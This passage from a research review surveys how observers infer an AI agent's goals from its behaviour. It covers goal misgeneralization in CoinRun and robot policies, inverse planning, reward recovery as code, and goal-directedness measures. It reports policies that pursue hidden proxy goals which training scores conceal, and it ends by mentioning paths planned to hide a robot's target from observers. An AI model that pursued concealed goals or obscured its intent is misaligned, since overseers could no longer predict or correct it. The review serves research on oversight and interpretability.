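Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours these contrived pairs, even though nobody would take them seriously as accounts of what someone wants. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, and the contrived pairs need hardly any more. A believable account of a person needs much more, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. This last claim is a conjecture that they support with evidence from psychology, since nobody has a formal definition of "believable".

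A reversed reward is harder to dismiss. If planner p and reward R fit the behaviour, so do reward −R and a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then does what p does. The new pair is only a couple of minus signs longer, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that pursues a goal well from one that pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help either, because the same construction works in each of them.

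People still judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share assumptions about sensible behaviour that they did not get from observation alone. These assumptions can be modest. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who uses the noisy model will infer a reward whose best policies are correct, even if the model is wrong in detail, provided that the agent tries every action at least occasionally and takes its best actions most often. That condition excludes the reversed planner. To rank all policies correctly, though, the observer needs the noisy model to be right in everything except β, and even a slightly wrong discount can cause very large errors.

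The two remedies, varied environments and an assumption about the planner, depend on each other. Once that assumption is made, varying the environments does help. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Cao and colleagues that combined behaviour from several environments to reduce the ambiguity left by reward shaping.

A trained robot is easier to inspect than a person in one respect, because an inspector can measure its skill separately from its goal. Fang and colleagues did this by removing the familiar object, and found that the policies could often handle the others. If the arm lifts mugs neatly whenever the table is otherwise empty, clumsiness is a poor explanation for why the mug ended up on the floor.

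### The coin at the end of the level

If two goals lead to the same actions in the training situations, training doesn't select for one over the other, and an observer can't tell from those actions which goal the policy has.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a policy still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is optimising a different reward. A policy that no longer acts capably in the new environment has failed in a more ordinary way.

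Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. A computer generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise a route. They trained agents with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with it at a random accessible spot. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

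In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels didn't seek out the coin when it was moved, and kept moving to the right, past it. The success rate alone would have hidden this, because the agent still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The replication attributes the small difference to the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

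Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin in the test levels, and larger shares helped more. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

Even "run to the end" was only one of several descriptions that fitted the agent's behaviour. In training the coin stood next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

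In another experiment, the intended goal was unclear. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and the test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about the colour or the shape, and the training reward was the same either way.

### How rare can the revealing cases be?

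Two per cent was enough in CoinRun, but it isn't a general threshold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare cases may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a proxy goal require different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once a policy is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with the proxy policy.

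The tests used three grid mazes, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%. In one, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese that is usually in the top left corner. After standard training, the mouse went to the corner rather than the cheese unless the cheese had been somewhere else in about 10% of the training levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a maze with keys and chests, but only 1% in a third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

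Their remedy is to have an adversary choose the training levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese away from the corner, so the mouse soon trains on many of them. In the corner maze, all the versions they tried worked when 1% of levels were revealing. The best version worked in all three mazes at every share above zero, but it needed an exact solution of each level to measure the shortfall. When the shortfall was estimated from the agent's own past scores, the same method did worse than standard training in the maze with keys and chests. The approach also depends on a correct reward in the rare levels and on being able to generate those levels.

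### Which of the fitting goals does a policy learn?

If the training reward doesn't distinguish between two goals, something else must determine which one the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents that learned to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze. Some agents had one training goal and others had two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

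The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing X over Y as

P(X over Y) = σ(score(X) − score(Y)),

where σ squeezes the difference to between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to some pairs identified the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in the training required consistent choices between objects.

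Agents tended to weigh shape more heavily than colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem, so a simple rule about which features networks prefer would have failed in one of the two studies. Agents trained on two goals in succession kept some preference for features of the first, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new ones, so reversing the order of training could change its final preferences considerably. Someone who watched only the last stage of training would see agents reaching the same object and couldn't tell these histories apart.

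A language model can show the same gap between training and later behaviour. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this gap in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught a small model to respond as one of two characters, with equal probability. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A. Its accuracy on these rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0.

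A model that answered under both labels would have earned just as much reward in training. But the first stage had provided no such character, so training selected Alice, along with her refusals. The researchers built the failure in, so the result can't show how often such failures arise naturally. It does show that a training score can rise while performance on identical questions collapses completely.

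### When the goal is a sentence

None of the maze agents was given a goal in words. An instruction to "get the coin" could make a policy less likely to learn to run to the right instead, but only if training includes situations where understanding the instruction makes a difference.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) compares two policies that could both result from training on LIBERO. One finds the object that the instruction names and acts on it. The other uses the instruction to retrieve a familiar family of movements. Since the demonstrations for each instruction usually follow much the same path, both policies fit them. The second policy does respond to language, unlike a policy that ignores the instruction and relies on vision alone.

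Chen and colleagues tested which description suited π0.5 better by changing the instruction or the scene in 381 trials and labelling what the robot did. In 69% of trials it followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task but sometimes another task from its training or a mixture. In 27% it did, or nearly did, what the changed situation required, and in 4% its movement became incoherent. The familiar behaviour was still valid under two of the milder changes. When those trials are excluded, the robot followed a familiar behaviour in 87% of the remaining 291. The labels involve some judgement, but a second person who labelled 117 of the trials mostly agreed.

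When the target moved by 10 cm, the arm followed it, so the policy wasn't simply replaying coordinates. The researchers also swapped two objects and then shifted them. In all nine of these trials, the arm tracked whichever object was now near the target's old place, regardless of which one the instruction named. These results add to the evidence from Grant and colleagues that π0.5 aims at places. The training place seems to determine which object the arm goes for, and the camera then guides the arm to that object.

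More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues trained policies on 25% to 100% of the original demonstrations, but after positions were swapped or the task changed, success was always at least 34 points lower than on the ordinary tasks. Showing the same instruction in scenes that call for different movements did help. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations for each policy, success with objects in unfamiliar positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. Like the randomly placed coins, these demonstrations make the two readings of the sentence lead to different actions.

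The policy must also be able to detect which action the scene requires. In one early attempt, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Single words can be ambiguous in the same way. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training data in which "red" always went with a downward movement. Every demonstration therefore fits "red" as a colour, a place or a direction. When the red object moves to the top, the learned downward movement conflicts with what the camera shows. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* uses the term referential ambiguity for instructions that could refer to more than one feature of an object. English speakers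 rarely notice the ambiguity because they immediately think of the ordinary meaning of "red".

### What the sentence adds

A written goal does record what the designer asked for, which behaviour can't show. Without that record, nobody could call the CoinRun agent's behaviour a failure, since running to the right is a fine goal for an agent to have. The record also helps to distinguish goal misgeneralization from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification, where the goal the developer or user gives is a poor stand-in for what they intended. A careful reader may be able to detect misspecification from the written goal, but not misgeneralization.

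The sentence also suggests which tests to run. For "pick up the red cube", an inspector can list goals that fit the training scenes, such as picking up the red object, the cube or the lower object, and set up a scene where these goals require different actions. The list will probably be incomplete, because a policy may respond to things the sentence doesn't mention. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where some goals could be stated explicitly and others could not. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice was often inexplicable.

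Knowing the sentence can even mislead an observer. Anyone who assumes that the policy is pursuing the written goal is making an assumption about its reward, and will see every departure from the sentence as a planning error. Chen and colleagues describe a case where that diagnosis would be wrong. When told to put a plate on the cabinet, π0.5 put the bowl there instead, as it had learned to do in training, with a clean grasp and a smooth path.

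## How can a goal be inferred from behaviour, and how reliable is the result?

To avoid being biased by an instruction, an inspector can treat it as one of several guesses about the policy's goal. They write down a few sentences that might describe the goal, work out what a policy with each goal would do, and see which prediction best fits the observed behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed this method, called inverse planning, in 2009 to explain how people understand each other's actions.

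### Comparing candidate sentences

Bayes' rule does the comparing. For a candidate goal g and a series of observed actions a₁, a₂, ... in states s₁, s₂, ...,

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) · Πₖ P(aₖ | sₖ, g).

P(g) is the probability the inspector gave the goal g before seeing the actions, and the product measures how well g predicts them. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which starts from situations described in words, computes the product with the noisily rational model, scoring each action by how efficiently it leads to g.

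Candidate goals are easier to compare when they are stated in words. A reward function can assign any number to any state, so there are infinitely many to compare, and most could not be described in a sentence. A list of sentences is short, and a person can read the one that best fits the behaviour. But the list is short because the inspector chose what to put on it before seeing any data.

Suppose a table holds a mug and a bowl, and the list has three sentences: "bring the mug", "bring the object on the left" and "bring the bowl". The inspector starts by giving each sentence equal probability and assumes that the policy acts on its goal 95% of the time.

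In the first twenty trials the mug is on the left, and the policy reaches for it every time. This has a probability of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 under both "bring the mug" and "bring the object on the left", so each ends up with a posterior probability of about one half, while "bring the bowl" is practically ruled out. The inspector then puts the mug on the right, and the policy reaches left again, for the bowl. That has a probability of 0.05 under "bring the mug" and 0.95 under "bring the object on the left", so the posterior probability of "bring the object on the left" rises to 95%.

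| Reaches to the left | "Mug" | "Left" | "Bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with the mug on the left | 50% | 50% | about 0% |
| 20 with the mug on the left, 1 with it on the right | 5% | 95% | about 0% |
| 1 in each arrangement | 4.8% | 90.5% | 4.8% |
| 2 in each arrangement | 0.3% | 99.4% | 0.3% |

Four trials split between two arrangements are better evidence of the goal than twenty-one trials, twenty of which use the same arrangement. Repetition is still useful for checking the 95% figure, because if the policy actually errs three times in ten, a single trial with the mug on the right raises the probability of "left" only to 70%.

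The operator's instruction belongs in the starting probabilities. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) applies inverse planning to people who give instructions, whose requests are evidence of what they want. A policy, however, gets its instruction from someone else and may ignore it. If an inspector started with 90% on the instructed goal, "bring the mug", and 5% on each alternative, the probability of "left" would still be only 51% after the twenty-one trials. A second trial with the mug on the right would raise the probability of "left" to 95%.

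### Choosing the scenes

Swapping objects or instructions is a simple case of a general strategy, in which the observer chooses the environments where the agent acts. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The mug example suggests why. If each scene rules out half of the remaining sentences, ten scenes are enough to narrow 1,024 sentences to one. In a maze experiment, the paper's method did much better than methods that watched the agent in a single environment. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the idea for an observer who picks the environments one after another but can't ask for a demonstration from a particular state.

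These methods require the inspector to put the agent into new environments. This is easy with a simulated robot, slower with a real robot arm, and impossible if the inspector has only old recordings.

### Goals that are not on the list

The probabilities always add up to 100%, even if every sentence on the list is wrong. Suppose the policy takes whichever object is nearer, a goal that isn't on the list. The inspector runs twenty trials with varied positions, and by chance the nearer object is on the left in 13 of them, the mug in 10 and the bowl in 10. Each extra correct prediction multiplies a sentence's odds by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so "left" beats each of the others by 19³, or 6,859 to 1. The inspector would report more than 99.9% confidence in "left", even though it was wrong in 7 of the 20 trials.

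The inspector can catch this mistake by counting how often the policy departs from the winning sentence, since a policy that follows its goal 95% of the time should depart from it in about one trial in twenty. But if the left object had been nearer in every trial, the count would have shown no problem, and the inspector could not have discovered the missing sentence from the results.

A longer list of candidate goals helps, but such lists grow quickly. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) gives the example of someone stacking lettered blocks to spell a word. Just 9 to 11 blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. The paper suggests that a person who sees an "n" placed on a "g" thinks of likely completions, such as "song", and tests only those. This works for familiar goals because people know which parts usually go together. It is less promising for a trained policy, which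 may have learned a goal that no person would think of, such as a preference for one corner of the table.

The assumption that the agent is noisily rational can also be wrong. It allows for random errors but not consistent ones, such as an arm that always lands 10 cm to the left of its target because its camera is badly calibrated. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) relaxed the assumption by modelling agents that plan a little way ahead, act, and plan again. Such an agent can start towards a dead end and turn back, and the method could infer its goal even when the agent failed to reach it. The method was more accurate than those based on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. A VLA that produces 50 actions at once may make different kinds of mistakes, so this model may not suit it.

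### GRACE: recovering a reward as code

A language model can write the candidate reward functions itself. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses one to infer them from demonstrations and write them as Python programs, which a person can read line by line.

The method starts with recordings of an expert and recordings of an agent that acts at random. The language model looks at a sample and writes several reward programs that should give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to the others. A fitness function measures how well each program r does this:

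f(r) = E_expert[ log D_r(s) ] + E_other[ log(1 − D_r(s)) ],

where D_r(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s)) is between 0 and 1 and rises with the reward. The language model then receives one of the better programs, along with states that the program scored badly, and rewrites it. The best programs survive, and the cycle repeats for up to about a hundred generations. In some experiments, the researchers also trained a policy on the best reward and added its behaviour to the negative examples, so that later programs had to exclude whatever loopholes the policy had found.

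GRACE was tested on 20 levels of BabyAI (a grid world with objects, doors and keys), four simulated bodies learning to move, and the clock app on an Android phone. With eight expert demonstrations per task, the BabyAI rewards reached an accuracy of 1.0 on recordings that the language model had not seen. The phone rewards also reached 1.0.

This accuracy means that every expert state scored higher than every negative state, not that the code matched the true reward. On the phone, the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar, so a program that only recognised the clock app could have passed much of the test.

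The policies trained on the recovered rewards are a stronger check. The table gives success rates on some BabyAI tasks. GAIL, an older method that trains a neural network to tell expert behaviour from the learner's, had 2,000 demonstrations per task.

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, with distractors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
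| Open a door identified by location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Put an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

Policies trained on GRACE's recovered rewards sometimes did better than policies trained on the true reward, because GRACE's programs also give partial credit for getting closer to the goal. But in the matching-door task, the policy trained on the recovered reward succeeded less than half as often as the one trained on the true reward, even though the recovered reward had separated all the test states correctly.

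Sapora and colleagues also report that the programs sometimes failed to capture the goal of a task. For the task with two doors, they often left out the order in which the agent had to open them. For a task that required sorting two balls into different rooms, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. The first mistake arose because the positive examples in BabyAI were only the final states of the demonstrations, and a final state with two open doors doesn't show which opened first. The researchers say that adding a suitable negative example, such as a run with the doors opened in the wrong order, fixes these errors, but someone must first notice what the program is missing.

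Readable code does make such gaps easier to notice. An early version of one BabyAI reward function gave the maximum score if the agent was next to the target or the target had disappeared from the grid. A later version gave it only if the target was directly in front of the agent. Anyone who can read Python can see the difference and design a scene to test it. The reward function for setting a timer gives the maximum score once the right digits are on the screen, whether or not the timer has started, and a reader can ask whether that would have satisfied the people in the recordings.

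The GRACE study doesn't show that the reward code captured the expert's true goal, and no one tested whether readers could find mistakes in the code. In BabyAI, the expert was a program built to solve each level, so its goal was already known. Reward functions covering many tasks also received the instruction, such as "the red ball", so the language model didn't have to infer that part of the goal from behaviour. Like other reward code, GRACE handles camera images poorly, which is a serious limit for inspecting VLAs because they rely on those images.

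### Describing a policy from its trajectories

In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked language models to reconstruct the policy itself instead of its reward. Twelve models watched 75 game-playing programs, each 29 to 443 lines long, without seeing their code. Each model had five rounds, with 20 new games per round, to write a program that made the same moves. It could also write up to five opponents per round to steer the hidden program into informative situations.

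The researchers measured the average distance between the two programs' actions on new games, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared it with the distance for a simple starting program. GPT-5, the best model, reduced the starting program's distance by 72%, and the weakest model reduced it by 34%. No model fully recovered more than 7 of the 75 programs. Stronger models have come out since, so the models available in late 2026 would probably do better.

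Letting the models write opponents for the hidden program improved the result in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average gain was only 0.05 for DeepSeek v4 Pro, 0.01 for GPT-5 and about zero for two weaker models. These gains are smaller than the mug example would suggest. The ordinary games already pitted the hidden program against many different opponents, so the models saw it in varied situations without writing any. The models also couldn't set up a chosen situation directly, only write an opponent that might bring it about.

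When GPT-5.4-mini received verbal summaries of the games instead of the recorded moves, its average distance rose from 0.23 to 0.35, although summaries helped in one of the five games. GPT-5's distance was 0.15 when it kept revising one program, but 0.23 when it wrote five complete candidates and a Bayesian-style method chose among them. Five candidates are few for programs this complex, and the method could not choose a better program than the best of the five.

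In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to explain agents' behaviour in ordinary English. The agents searched a building for victims under rubble. Some cleared rubble as soon as they found it, and others explored every room first. In certain states, both kinds took the same next step for different reasons. The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain that step from either the raw sequence of states and actions or a short list of rules from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent.

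When the agent's strategy was to explore first, GPT-4 identified it in none of 20 ambiguous cases when given the raw sequence, and in 90% when given the rules. With the raw sequence, it nearly always assumed that the agent was trying to clear rubble, which is what most people would do in a building full of trapped victims. In Bayesian terms, it gave that goal such a high starting probability that the evidence made no difference. A newer model might do better, but any observer who finds one goal much more natural than another could make the same mistake.

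Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times higher with explanations based on the rules than with no explanation. They were 14 times higher than with explanations based on the raw sequence, so the raw-sequence explanations seem to have been worse than none. But participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds, and they couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. Some accepted an explanation that didn't fit the agent because it could have been true of a different agent.

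People can also infer a goal by choosing among candidate descriptions. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) describes a single policy that controls many game characters, each with a written personality. Thirty people read a list of coarse labels for a character's actions and chose which of two personality descriptions had produced them. They were right 68.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At least 80% of answers were correct on 15 of the 30 items, but fewer than 40% were correct on five others, which is worse than guessing. The labels left out much of what the characters did, so a video might have helped. But the task was easier than an inspector's usually is, because there were only two candidates and one was always right.

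### How goal-directed is a policy?

Before asking which goal a policy has, an inspector might want to know whether any goal predicts its behaviour well. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. For a policy π, a candidate reward U and n possible actions, they compute

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ],

where π_β is the noisily rational policy for U. The score is the amount by which the best such policy predicts the actions better than random guessing does.

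In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

The candidate goal for a language-conditioned policy has to include the instruction. For example, suppose a robot arm always takes the object it is asked for, and half the requests are for the mug and half for the bowl. The arm scores zero against the goal "get the mug", because it takes the mug half the time, but 0.69 against "get the object named in the instruction".

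A high score doesn't show that the goal has been identified correctly. In the twenty trials with the mug on the left, "mug" and "left" would score the same. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since the formula allows a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues add that the score depends on which variables the researcher measures, that computing it requires running policies in the environment, and that it can change when the situations change. In its training levels, for example, the CoinRun agent would have looked strongly directed at the coin.

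A low score may just mean that the agent lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's result with what it could have achieved given its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

They estimate the abilities from separate subtasks. Suppose an agent measures and stacks blocks well enough to build a 20 cm tower, while random choices would produce a 14 cm one. If the agent builds an 18 cm tower, it gains 4 of the possible 6 cm over random choices, so its score is 4/6, or about 0.67. Most of the language models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. Many measured the blocks less carefully when measuring was only one step in a larger job. For robots, Fang and colleagues' test with the trained object removed similarly separates skill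 from choice.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high success rate doesn't mean the goal explains all of an agent's behaviour. The researchers told a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reach a goal square in a grid. In one version, the grid contained a key that was useless because there was no door. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. "Reach the goal square" describes this agent well, but someone who used that description to predict its route would sometimes be wrong, usually by missing a move towards the key.

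Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always add more detail to the description. They conclude that a score only reflects how well a particular model fits the system. That seems right, but it matters less for an inspector with a practical purpose. If two descriptions of a robot's goal lead to the same actions in every scene where the robot will work, the inspector doesn't have to choose between them, although it is hard to know in advance which scenes those are.

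### When the goal is known and the behaviour still isn't

Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do, because its choices also depend on what it has learned about the world. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the observer knows the agent's reward, and that the agent always picks the action it expects to be best and has perfectly learned the effects of its actions in the familiar environment.

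Bellot and colleagues give an example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments. Among the patients observed so far, the first treatment works for 40% and the second for 60%. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and the system now has to treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the illness that agree on every observation so far. Under one model, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer who knows exactly what the system is trying to achieve still can't predict its choice, because they can't tell which model it has learned.

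More can be said when the new situation resembles common old ones. In this example, the smallest advantage that the second treatment could have over the first, under any model that fits the data, is

P₂(level, success) + P₁(level, failure) − 1.

P₂(level, success) is the share of patients on the second treatment who had that blood pressure and recovered, and P₁(level, failure) is the share on the first who had it and did not recover. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out the first treatment. The sum can be positive only if more than half of the patients already had that blood pressure. An observer can therefore make firm predictions about changes that make a common condition more common, but often not about changes that produce rare or new conditions.

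### Motion that gives the goal away

A robot can also make the observer's job easier. In 2013 Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished two properties of a movement. It is predictable if it is what someone who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual measure of legibility for a path ξ that lasts until time T:

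Legibility(ξ) = ∫₀ᵀ P(g* | ξ₀→ₜ) f(t) dt / ∫₀ᵀ f(t) dt.

Here g* is the robot's actual target, P(g* | ξ₀→ₜ) is the probability an observer assigns to that target after seeing the path up to time t, and f(t) gives more weight to early moments.

Suppose a mug and a bowl stand side by side, and the arm is reaching for the bowl, on the right. A straight path is efficient, but its first half could lead to either object. An observer might assign the bowl probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 at four moments with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives a legibility of 0.64. If the arm swings out to the right first, the probabilities might be 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which gives a legibility of 0.85. The second path is longer, and an observer who already knew the target might find it odd.

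The robot needs a model of the observer to compute the probabilities. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes the standard model, which assumes that people expect the goal that the path so far would reach most efficiently. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that researchers usually build such models by hand, and proposes learning them from data. Learned policies can also produce legible motion. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), the earlier system Legibility Diffuser does this with classifier-free guidance, the technique that Fang and colleagues adapted to strengthen the effect of instructions.

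*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) reports on a 2015 study by Dragan and colleagues in which people had to act on their guess about a robot's target. In that study, legible motion made the robot seem easier to interpret and the teamwork smoother. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) extends the idea to robots that help a person steer. The arm's motion shows which target the robot has inferred for the person, who can correct it before the arm gets there.

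This is valuable to someone standing next to a robot, who could stop π0.5 sooner if it swung out clearly towards the wrong cup. But the movement reveals only the target of that one reach, not the rule that selected it. The robot also has to be built to reveal its target, and the same calculation can be used to hide it. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* describes how to plan paths that some observers can read easily and others can't.
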